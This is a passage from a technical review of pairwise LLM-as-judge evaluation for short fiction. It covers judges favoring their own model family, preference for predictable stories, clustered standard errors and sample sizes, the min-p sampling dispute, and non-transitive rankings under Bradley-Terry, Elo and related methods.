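With the candidate held fixed, Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 points when the judge came from their own family, Gemma gained 8.4 and Llama gained 3.4. A simpler calculation that doesn't hold the candidate fixed shows the Qwen judge favoring its family by 16 points and the Yi judge showing no favoritism, because the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst.

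Judges still favored text from their own model family when Awuni and colleagues' regression controlled for length, similarity of style and other features, and when it also included human judgments of which answer was better. This favoritism may come from familiarity. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability in text from their own family as in text from other families. Adding token probability to the regression reduced the family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116. The reduction doesn't prove that familiarity causes the favoritism, since something else could make a text both easier for a judge to predict and more likely to be chosen.

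The average gain of 6.7 points probably understates these judges' favoritism. Their verdicts conflicted on 55% of pairs when the order changed, and each conflict counted as half a win for each text, which hides any favoritism in those pairs.

Other studies have found smaller effects or none. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made a similar comparison for written feedback on stories and found differences of +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no detectable favoritism in three families after allowing for real differences in quality. The size of the effect evidently depends on the judges and the task.

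Hiding the writer's name does little to stop a judge from favoring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias.

### When the regression cannot separate favoritism from quality

OSCAR, the model from the previous section, handles favoritism with a column that equals 1 if only the first text comes from the judge's family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient can differ from judge to judge. When an evaluator compares two settings of one model, the column is always 0 because both texts come from the judge's family or neither does. Favoritism is therefore mainly a problem when comparing different models.

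Liu and colleagues give an example in which the column doesn't work. In it, families X and Y each supply one candidate and one judge, and both judges pick each candidate half the time in both orders. The natural conclusion is that the candidates are equally good and the judges are fair.

The same verdicts would occur if X's candidate were better by 1 log-odds, X's judge penalized its own family by 1, and Y's judge favored its own family by 1, because each judge's bias would cancel the candidate's lead. A fair judge would pick X's candidate 73% of the time in this case, but 50% of the time if the candidates were equal.

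More verdicts from the same two judges wouldn't help. After accounting for position, the data give only two numbers, each judge's log-odds of picking X's candidate, but there are three unknowns: the difference in quality, X's judge's favoritism and Y's judge's favoritism. Comparing the judges with each other, as Awuni and colleagues did, would show no favoritism in either case, since both judges give X's candidate the same win rate. Liu and colleagues prove that adding any number of candidates and judges from the same two families doesn't solve the problem.

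A judge from a third family, Z, solves it if Z has no candidate in the experiment. Its family column is 0 in every row, so its verdicts depend only on quality, position and any other measured features. If the Z judge picks X's candidate half the time after adjusting for position and the other measured features, the candidates are equally good. If it picks X's candidate 73% of the time and is as sensitive to quality as the other judges, X's candidate leads by 1 log-odds, and subtracting that lead from the other two judges' log-odds gives their biases. The method relies on Z being neutral. A judge trained on text from X's models might favor similar text, and the regression would count that preference as quality.

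### Do trained judges favor predictable stories?

The link between favoritism and familiarity is a particular concern for fiction. Training a raw language model to be an assistant tends to make its writing more predictable. If the same training also made the model prefer predictable writing as a judge, stories would lose comparisons for being more original.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with seven checkpoints (saved versions) from two families of 7-billion-parameter models. OLMo-2 supplied four: the raw base model, one trained to imitate example answers (SFT), one trained further on ranked pairs of answers (DPO), and a final version. Zephyr supplied a base, an SFT and a DPO checkpoint. Each checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Removing 11 empty stories left 1,389.

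The researchers measured predictability with a surprise score. A language model is given the prompt followed by the story, and the score is the average negative log probability it assigns to each next token. They included the prompt because short texts otherwise look unpredictable. One OLMo-2 story was just the word "Silence", which scored as highly surprising without context.

The writing became more predictable after training. When scored by the other family's base model, stories from the trained OLMo-2 checkpoints were 7% to 9% less surprising than their own base model's stories, and those from the trained Zephyr checkpoints were 24% to 25% less surprising.

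Each checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders. The two stories in a pair answered the same prompt but came from different stages of training. Base models can't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers recorded the probability that the judge's next token would be A or B, and averaged it over the two orders. For each judge they fitted:

probability of picking story x over story y = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

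This is a regression on the probability itself rather than on its log-odds. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when the lengths are equal. The table gives b for the question of which story is "better", together with the results of a competence check:

| Judge | Slope b, asked which is "better" | Preferred intact to scrambled story, asked which is "better" | Preferred intact to scrambled story, asked which is "more creative" |
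|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

The OLMo-2 judges slightly favored predictable stories both before and after training. The stories in a typical pair differed in surprise by 0.40. At that difference, the slope gave the more predictable story an extra 2.8 percentage points for the final judge and 2.3 for the base judge. Zephyr's estimates moved the other way. Ten prompts are too few to rule out some drift toward predictable stories, but the upper bound on that drift was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most.

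The study provides weaker evidence on whether judges like predictable writing in general. Each pair compares different stages of training, and models at later stages write more predictably, so a preference for predictability is hard to distinguish from a preference for the style of trained models. Adding a column for the stage of training to the regression, on longer stories only, shrank the OLMo-2 trained judges' slopes for "better" to near zero and changed the sign of two of the three.

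Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to use one model to build pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking the model for an improbable story made no clear difference to the surprise score. Raising the temperature to 1.3 did, but some stories stopped making sense. In one, a river appears on a map and then "hasn't existed for centuries". When they instead chose the less predictable of two ordinary stories, several of the chosen stories also had broken logic. They therefore never ran the judges on these pairs. If a judge rejected such stories, the reason might be their incoherence, and adjusting for predictability would remove that legitimate penalty too.

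### "Better" and "more creative" are different questions

In the competence check, each judge compared 60 intact stories with copies containing the same words in random order. A judge passed if it preferred the intact story at least 80% of the time. All seven judges passed when asked which story was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed, but all five trained judges failed.

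Most of the trained judges answered "A" in both orders, so they chose the scrambled words about 50% of the time. Zephyr's SFT judge chose them 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it rated unusual text as creative even when the text made no sense.

The researchers tried both questions on the two SFT judges with and without the usual chat formatting, and only the change of word made a difference. The original question also asked, ungrammatically, for the "more better" response, but both SFT judges passed with corrected wording too.

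A judge that fails on scrambled text may still be useful on real stories. When both stories were intact, the trained judges gave varied answers about creativity, some of them sensible. Passing is also limited evidence of a good judge, because even when asked which story was better, the judges preferred a story that fitted the prompt to one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

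These are small models, and a current leading model may have no trouble with the word "creative". An evaluator can check this cheaply before paying for the real comparisons, by scrambling a few dozen stories and running them through the judge with the exact question the experiment will use.

Training also changed how the judges responded to length, and the direction depended on the question. For OLMo-2's final judge, doubling a story's length made it about 7 percentage points more likely to be picked as more creative and about 11 points less likely to be picked as better. The DPO judge from Zephyr preferred longer stories on both questions. An evaluator therefore has to estimate a separate length coefficient for each judge and question. Even then, a negative coefficient may partly reflect a dislike of unfinished stories, because the 220-token limit in this study cut off some of the longest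 ones.

### How much the adjustments change a ranking

On tasks with correct answers, these adjustments seem to matter little. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. An automated judge without access to the answer key compared two answers at a time and chose the one it rated more likely to be correct. On four of the benchmarks, the resulting Bradley-Terry ranking differed from the ranking by true accuracy on only 6% to 9% of model pairs.

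Adjusting for length, formatting and the judge's own model family improved those rankings slightly at most. This is surprising because in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. But the weaker models' answers often had other visible flaws, such as repeated text after the final answer.

In one experiment, Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one of the two answers. When both answers were right or both wrong, adding it to answer A cut A's chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was right, the repetition had no clear effect.

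Liu and colleagues' data on chatbot answers also show small effects. Adding length alone to their model reduced its prediction error by 1% or less on each of four datasets, and adding family alone reduced it by less than half a percent, far less than adding position did. But even when a feature improves prediction only slightly on average, controlling for it can greatly change a particular model's rank. On AlpacaEval, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places when length was controlled for.

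Remeli and Hardt leave open whether their result applies to open-ended tasks. Fiction may cause more trouble, for two reasons. First, a story prompt has no correct answer, so every comparison resembles those in which repetition changed the verdict. Second, an evaluator comparing two settings of the same model is usually looking for a small difference in quality, and a modest preference for longer stories could easily outweigh it.

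## How many independent observations does such an experiment have?

In the running example of 100 swapped pairs, A won 116 of 200 verdicts, or 58%. The usual standard error of a proportion, √(p(1−p)/n), is 0.035 when n is 200. But this formula assumes that all 200 verdicts are independent, and the judge gave two on each pair. A text that wins from one slot is more likely to win from the other, so the second verdict on a pair adds less information than the first.

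To allow for this, the evaluator can average the two verdicts on each pair into a single score of 1, ½ or 0. The win rate is still 0.58, but the standard error now comes from 100 scores. Their variance is 0.1436, which gives a standard error of √(0.1436/100) = 0.038.

The two figures are close because this judge is often inconsistent. If C is the order consistency and the judge can't declare ties, the variance of the pair scores is p(1−p) − (1−C)/4. Each inconsistent pair scores ½, close to the average, which narrows the spread. A perfectly consistent judge's second verdict adds nothing, so the correct standard error is √2 times the one for 200 independent verdicts. For a win rate of 58% on 100 pairs:

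| Order consistency | Standard error by pair | Independent verdicts with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.034 | 205 |
| 60% | 0.038 | 170 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 126 |
| 90% | 0.047 | 111 |
| 100% | 0.049 | 100 |

Inconsistency also pulls the win rate toward 50%, so the smaller standard error doesn't make inconsistent judges more informative. In the earlier variant with 70 inconsistent pairs, the standard error falls to 0.027, but A's lead over 50% falls from 8 points to 4. The lead is then 1.5 standard errors, compared with 2.1 in the main example.

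A worse mistake is to give each text its own row in the data table, recording whether it won. The table then has 400 rows, but the result in B's row is determined by the result in A's, since one text wins when the other loses. A regression that treats the rows as independent counts every verdict twice, so the standard error of A's win rate shrinks to 0.025 and the p-value for A's lead drops from about 0.035 to 0.001. Even 0.035 is slightly too low with so few pairs. An exact test on the 60 consistent pairs, which split 38 to 22, gives 0.052.

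### Pairs that share a prompt, a text or a judge

Suppose each candidate writes ten stories for each of 20 prompts, making 200 pairs. If the piano-tuner prompt suits A, A may win most of the ten pairs for that prompt, but those wins are weak evidence of how A does on other prompts. The verdicts on one prompt are therefore not independent, and such a group is called a cluster.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. If each prompt has 10 pairs and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and 200 pairs carry as much information as about 71 independent ones. The formula also applies to the two orders of a pair. In the running example, m is 2 and ρ is 0.18, so the 200 verdicts are equivalent to 200/1.18, or about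 170, independent ones.

The correlation varies widely with what the observations share. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for math problems built from the same template, but typically below 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Drawing 100 math problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates raised the standard deviation of a model's score from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another. All these tests have correct answers, so anyone evaluating stories should estimate the correlation from their own data.

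Experiments with many candidates have another source of dependence between observations. If 12 candidates answer the same prompts and each is compared with every other, each story appears in 11 pairs. An unusually good story therefore improves its candidate's results against all 11 opponents. Clustering by prompt accounts for this dependence, but clustering by pair does not.

Sharing prompts also makes comparisons between settings more precise. Suppose settings C and D each win about half of their 200 comparisons with the same baseline, one comparison per prompt. Each win rate has a standard error of 0.035. The standard error of the difference between them is 0.050 if their results are uncorrelated, but only 0.035 if C and D tend to win on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.5. Miller recommends computing the difference question by question, which automatically accounts for the correlation.

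Extra judges add verdicts but no new stories. Averaging five judges' verdicts on one pair can reduce the effect of each judge's quirks, but it can't show whether A's next story will be better than B's. All five judges' verdicts on a prompt therefore belong in one cluster. The resulting interval applies to that panel of judges. To generalize to other judges, an evaluator would also have to treat the judges as a sample, and five judges are a very small sample.

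### Computing the error

Several methods allow for clusters, and none of them are new. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for comparing evaluations and notes that all the library's routines are decades old.

Cluster-robust standard errors keep the ordinary estimate and change only its error. For a win rate, the evaluator subtracts the average from each verdict, adds up the remainders within each cluster, squares the totals and sums the squares. With pairs as clusters, the running example gives:

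- 38 pairs where A won twice: 38 × (2 × 0.42)² = 26.8
- 22 pairs where B won twice: 22 × (2 × −0.58)² = 29.6
- 40 inconsistent pairs: 40 × (0.42 − 0.58)² = 1.0

The total is 57.4, and its square root divided by the 200 verdicts is 0.038, as before. Regression software applies the same idea to each coefficient. Clustering also corrects the error from double counting, because both copies of a verdict fall in the same cluster.

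The bootstrap estimates the error by drawing prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original experiment, keeping all the verdicts on each. The regression is then refitted to this sample. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates gives an interval. Resampling individual verdicts instead would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because its paraphrases of one question are not independent.

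A random-effects model adds a term for each prompt to the regression and assumes that these terms follow a normal distribution. Dubois and colleagues use such terms for judges and the items they grade. In pairwise data, the prompt's term must shift the result toward the same candidate whichever slot that candidate is in. A separate intercept for each prompt, a common software default, lets the position effect vary between prompts but still assumes that A's lead is the same on all of them. Random effects also change the estimate, as in the earlier comparison between A's lead in a typical pair and its lead across all pairs.

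All of these methods need a reasonable number of prompts. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%. When Qiu resampled whole templates, coverage was 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. With 40 programming tasks, coverage was 91% when the tasks came from eight software projects, 53% with two projects and zero with one. A bootstrap over a single cluster draws that cluster every time, so it can't measure how much clusters differ.

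Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from a pilot experiment or earlier results and multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. For the share of problems solved in one attempt, the correction brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs. It worked less well for a score based on 16 attempts, where pilot estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61 and coverage was as low as 76%.

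Small experiments have a separate problem even when every observation is independent. Miller relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many observations approximately follows a bell curve, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many evaluations are too small for this approximation. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals, which handle small samples better, or Bayesian intervals.

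That shortfall matters less for close contests, because the bell-curve formula does worst when the true accuracy is near 0 or 100%, and Bowyer and colleagues drew accuracies from the whole range. With 100 independent verdicts and a true win rate of 50%, the formula's coverage is 94.3%. Their results for clustered questions are more worrying, since even clustered standard errors gave poor coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with clusters was accurate at every sample size, though the data were simulated from the same model it assumed.

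Choosing the right clusters doesn't correct a biased estimate. Liu and colleagues tested this in their OSCAR simulations, in which five judges each compared the same pair once per prompt, in one order. With terms for position, length and model family, and with prompts as clusters, 95% intervals for the win probabilities covered the true values 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. Treating the verdicts as independent reduced coverage to between 82.8% and 84.1%, which corresponds to standard errors about 30% too small.

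Without the bias terms, coverage was 55.3% with 1,000 verdicts and 36.3% with 10,000, even with clustering by prompt. More data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values. The biases were unusually harmful in this design because the wordier text came first on 85% of prompts. The smallest simulated experiment had 200 prompts, so these results can't be used to judge experiments with only a few.

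### How many prompts does a 55% win rate need?

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the candidates are equal. Adapting Miller's sample-size formula to a win rate gives:

number of prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here v is the variance of the score on one prompt, and d is the distance from 50%, or 0.05. With one pair per prompt, shown once in random order, v is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, and the experiment needs 778 prompts. If the judge sees both orders and is 60% consistent, v falls to 0.1475 and the number of prompts to 464. (Miller's own worked example asks for 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, but contains a slip. Its assumptions give a variance of 1/12, not 1/9, and therefore 727 questions.)

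The evaluator could also ask the judge to repeat its verdicts or have the candidates write more stories per prompt. Suppose that 5% of verdicts change when the judge repeats an identical request, and that ρ is 0.2 for pairs from the same prompt. These designs then have the same chance of detecting the 55% win rate:

| Design | Prompts | Texts | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt, judged once in each order | 464 | 928 | 928 |
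| One pair per prompt, judged five times in each order | 432 | 864 | 4,320 |
| Four pairs per prompt, judged once in each order | 186 | 1,488 | 1,488 |

Collecting nearly five times as many verdicts reduces the number of prompts needed by only 32. Judging the same pair repeatedly averages out the judge's random noise, but most of the variance comes from real differences between pairs, which repeats don't reduce. Writing more stories per prompt helps more, but requires 60% more texts in total.

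The number of prompts also limits precision. With 50 prompts and a ρ of 0.2, the data are equivalent to at most 50/0.2 = 250 independent pairs, however many stories are generated, so the smallest win rate the experiment could reliably detect is about 57%. The limit disappears only if the evaluator cares about only those 50 prompts, as a company might if its product used a fixed list.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the noise in comparisons between models into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the models' varying answers. The noise from varying answers was usually larger. On a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from varying answers. If stories behave the same way, generating several stories per prompt is a good use of money when suitable prompts are scarce. When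 there are plenty of prompts, writing each new pair for a new prompt is at least as good, because it averages out both kinds of noise.

Miller advises against lowering the candidates' temperature to reduce the noise in their writing. Doing so changes the model's behavior, so the evaluator would be testing a different candidate. It can also turn variation between answers to the same question into larger differences between questions, which resampling cannot remove.

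### Choosing the best of many settings

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 settings that are all exactly as good as the baseline, with 200 independent verdicts on each. If the results for different settings are also independent, the highest-scoring one will win about 56.6% of its comparisons on average, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better than the baseline. Shared prompts make the results rise and fall together, which lowers both figures somewhat, but the top score will still be too high on average.

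The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 settings, a p-value must be below 0.0025, which here requires a win rate of almost 61%. This limits false positives but doesn't correct the best setting's inflated score. To correct that, the evaluator needs to compare new stories from the best setting and the baseline, using prompts that played no part in choosing that setting, and report the score from this second test.

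Choices about the analysis can inflate a result in the same way. In the running example, dropping the inconsistent pairs raises A's win rate from 58% to 63%. An evaluator who sees both figures before choosing can favor the more exciting one without meaning to. It is safer to write down in advance how the analysis will treat inconsistent pairs, ties, length and clusters, and how small a difference counts as negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its limits for a negligible difference in advance and includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. For stories, an evaluator could compare a setting with itself, where a win rate far from 50% would suggest a problem.

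### The dispute over min-p sampling

When a model chooses its next token, min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 80%, the cutoff is 8%. The older top-p method keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) reported that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of writing, especially at high temperatures. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the evidence and disagreed.

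In the creative-writing test, GPT-4 Turbo compared texts written under 37 settings with texts from a fixed baseline, making about 700 comparisons for most settings. The highest win rate was 56.5% ± 3.7 points, for min-p at a temperature of 1.5. A second run of the same setting with a different random seed won 52.9%, with a similar margin, so its interval includes 50%. A gap of that size between two runs is unsurprising, but the main results table gives only the higher figure. The margins match the formula for independent comparisons, so they are too narrow if many comparisons shared a prompt.

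Schaeffer and colleagues found that the min-p team had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain temperature sampling. This gave min-p more chances to get a high score by luck. At a temperature of 1.0, the min-p paper also reported the higher of two min-p results (52.0% instead of 50.1%) and the lower of two top-p results (50.1% instead of 50.4%). A later version corrects the top-p figure to 50.4%. The correction matters for fair reporting, but all of these differences are well within the margin of error.

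Schaeffer and colleagues also ran their own comparison on math problems, using each method's best score across an equal number of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. In a rerun after the min-p team objected to the prompt format, min-p scored higher on 2 of 12 models.

Chance can't explain one of the results in min-p's favor. At a temperature of 1.5, top-p with p between 0.90 and 0.98 won at most 2% of its comparisons, while several min-p settings won more than half. Min-p evidently keeps text readable at temperatures where those top-p settings fail. But top-p at a temperature of 0.8 won 51.3%, only 1.6 percentage points less than the second run of the best min-p setting. These win rates therefore give little reason to expect better stories from min-p if the user can lower the temperature.

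The min-p team also asked people to rate stories for quality and diversity. They pooled the ratings from all settings into one test and reported a significant advantage over top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the settings meant to produce diverse stories, comparing min-p with top-p and with plain sampling. Min-p had the higher average in all 12, but only five differences were significant, and only one after a Bonferroni correction.

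Both analyses treat the readers as the independent observations. More than 50 readers took part, but they all read the same three stories for each setting, and every story answered the same prompt, "Write me a creative story?" The tests can show whether other readers would probably prefer those particular stories, but not whether min-p would do better on another prompt, however many readers there are.

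## Do the results depend on what each text is compared with?

The min-p experiment ranked its settings by their win rates against one fixed baseline. Such a ranking holds against other opponents if a single score can represent each candidate's quality. Under that assumption, if A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1 both times, so A should beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. Preferences that don't fit a single score per candidate are non-transitive. In the extreme case, C beats A and the three candidates form a cycle.

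### A cycle that the scores hide

Suppose three candidates write stories for 300 prompts, and a judge with no position effect and no noise ranks them like this:

| Prompts | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ghost stories | A | B | C |
| 100 comedies | B | C | A |
| 100 romances | C | A | B |

A beats B on the ghost stories and the romances, winning 200 of 300 comparisons. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. In log-odds, A leads B by 0.69 and B leads C by 0.69. On a single scale, A would therefore lead C by 1.39 and win 80% of their comparisons, but it wins 33%.

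A Bradley-Terry fit gives the three candidates equal scores because each won 300 of its 600 comparisons. It predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, so a reader who saw only the scores would conclude that the candidates are interchangeable. With a single baseline, the winner depends on which candidate is the baseline. C ranks first when the baseline is A, A ranks first when it is B, and B ranks first when it is C.

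The judge's choices in this example are consistent, and the cycle appears only when the evaluator adds up the results over different kinds of prompt. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) found many such cycles in scores that ten automated judges had given to 63 systems' answers on Arena-Hard. Each answer had one score per judge, so no judge could produce a cycle on a single question. But when they counted wins among seven similar systems over five questions at a time, 35% of the 3,600 resulting sets of comparisons contained a cycle. With so few questions in each set, many of these cycles are probably due to chance and would disappear with more data.

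### Cycles in a judge's own preferences

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges contradict themselves on a single prompt. They used 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the team averaged the judge's probabilities for each answer.

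They examined four trios of models. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in ability, and on 8% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of instructions for every trio. Choosing by coin toss would give non-transitive preferences 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences were not much more coherent than random ones. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed with the order of the answers.

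Position bias explains many of the cycles. For GPT-4 Turbo, showing both orders instead of one random order reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44%. Some cycles remained even on instructions where the order never changed a preference. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

Most of these contradictions averaged out. Over the whole set of instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts produced no cycle among the 20 models, although the margins did not always add up. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also a candidate, won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. On a single scale, GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. This difference of 0.19 in log-odds could be noise, since its standard error would be about 0.13 with 805 independent verdicts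 per pairing.

### How much the baseline matters

Xu, Ruis and colleagues also built 20 rankings, each with a different model as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. These figures make the rankings look less stable than they are, because one swap between nearly equal models changes two positions. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 68% to 67% when Llama 3 70B was the baseline, but trailed it by 68% to 72% when Claude 3 Opus was. A one-point lead on 805 instructions can't establish an order, so sampling error accounts for some of the instability.

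The team's remedy was a round robin, in which every model meets every other and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores. They compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena's human one. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and the published correlations imply these numbers of pairs in the wrong order:

| | Fixed baseline | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| Without length control | 35 | 30 |
| With length control | 17 | 13 |

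The round robin corrected four or five pairs but needed 190 pairings instead of 19. Length control corrected 17 or 18, so on this benchmark length bias caused far more errors than the fixed baseline did. The team also tried a tournament that uses fewer pairings by matching each new model with opponents near its current rating. It needs about log₂(M) pairings to add a model to a leaderboard of M models, and it agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the round robin did.

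The results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that comparing all pairs mainly helps by protecting against a bad baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from all pairs had a Kendall correlation of 0.495 with human rankings, while rankings from each of the 22 single baselines averaged 0.480. With o3-mini as the baseline, two candidates got different verdicts on 61% of prompts on average, compared with 45% with o3. A trial on ten prompts was enough to identify the least useful baselines.

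They recommend skipping the outside baseline when there are only three candidates, since comparing all three pairs requires no more comparisons. If the experiment has a natural baseline, such as the prompt now in use, the evaluator should compare each alternative with it and draw no conclusions about how the alternatives would compare with one another.

### When win rate and average success disagree

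Even without cycles, a win rate can rank candidates differently from their average quality. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* gives an example with two prompts, each of which has one good answer and one bad one. The win rates here are averages over both opponents and both prompts:

| Model | Success, prompt 1 | Success, prompt 2 | Mean success | Win rate, ties earn nothing | Win rate, ties earn half |
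|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.5% | 50.4% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.7% | 49.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 50.0% |

Model 1 has the highest mean success, but its win rate is the lowest when ties count as zero. It wins more often than it loses against each opponent, by 15.4% to 14.4% against model 2 and by 15.5% to 15.0% against model 3. It still comes last because models 2 and 3 tie less often with each other than with model 1, and each wins about 17% of their comparisons with each other.

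Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. Mean success is how often a user gets a good answer, while this win rate is how often the user gets a strictly better answer than a rival would have given. Counting a tie as half a win makes the rankings agree here, because the win rate on each prompt then equals 50% plus half the difference in success.

When quality comes in degrees, a candidate can win most comparisons and still have the lower average quality, even if ties count as half a win. Suppose every story by candidate A deserves 6 out of 10, while 60% of B's stories deserve 5 and 40% deserve 10. B's average is 7, but A wins 60% of comparisons. An editor should choose B if they publish every story, or if they generate ten and keep the best. A is the better choice for someone who wants the best chance of winning a single comparison.

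### Sharing randomness between candidates

In coupled generation, the models share random numbers. This changes which texts are paired, but not how likely each model is to produce any given text.

On prompt 1, model 2 beats model 1 in 28.8% of independent comparisons and loses 20.8%. With the coupling the paper analyzes, model 2 wins 8% and never loses, because whenever model 1 draws the good answer, model 2 does too. Model 2 still leads by eight points, but its other wins and all its losses have become ties. If ties count as zero, the average win rates in the example fall to 5.3%, 2.3% and 3.0%, which puts the models in the same order as mean success.

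The effect was largest between similar models. In the paper's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and a compressed 8-bit version of it had nearly equal average win rates under independent sampling (38.6% and 38.3%). Coupling lowered these to 36.7% and 35.6%, making the difference between the models statistically clear, and raised the number of ties between them by 24%.

This suits comparisons between two settings of one model, provided the evaluator controls the random numbers. But the models in the experiment had instructions to answer concisely. Two long stories that diverge at an early word may have little in common afterward, so the gain could be smaller for fiction.

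### Different algorithms on the same results

When results contain a cycle, any ranking must contradict some of them, and algorithms differ in which ones they contradict. Liu, Chen and Yan give an example with four candidates. If we divide their log-odds by ten to make the win rates realistic, C beats A 92% of the time, A beats B 82%, A beats D 69%, D beats C 65%, B beats C 62% and B beats D 55%.

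The order A, B, D, C contradicts only one result, the fewest possible, but that result is C's 92% win rate over A. The order C, A, B, D contradicts two narrow results instead, and it makes the whole set of results most probable. A Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons ranks candidates by total wins, which gives C, A, D, B.

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) ran Elo, Glicko, a Markov chain method and Bradley-Terry on the same human votes. Elo, which comes from chess, updates two ratings after each match, and Glicko adds a measure of how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain method simulates walkers that move from model to model, usually toward the winner, and ranks models by how often the walkers visit them.

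The team looked for chains in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third, and counted how many of these each ranking kept in order. They also predicted the number of wins in a held-out quarter of the data, scored by F1, where 1 is perfect:

| Algorithm | Chains kept, Chatbot Arena | Chains kept, SLAM | F1, Chatbot Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
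| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

In SLAM, a small dataset on specialized tasks, each of the 11 models had about 500 matches, and the four rankings were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. In the Chatbot Arena data, models had between 954 and 30,416 matches, and the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. The choice of algorithm therefore matters much less when the evaluator can give each model about the same number of matches.

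Daynauth and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry for small or balanced datasets and Glicko for large, uneven ones. They advise against Elo because its ratings depend on the order of the matches and on how much each result changes them. They attribute Bradley-Terry's weak predictions on Chatbot Arena partly to its overrating strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo. This explanation is puzzling because a maximum-likelihood fit reproduces each model's total wins in the data it was fitted to, and GPT-4 Turbo had over 16,000 wins and losses. Differences in how the algorithms handled ties may be the real cause.

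### A leaderboard for short fiction

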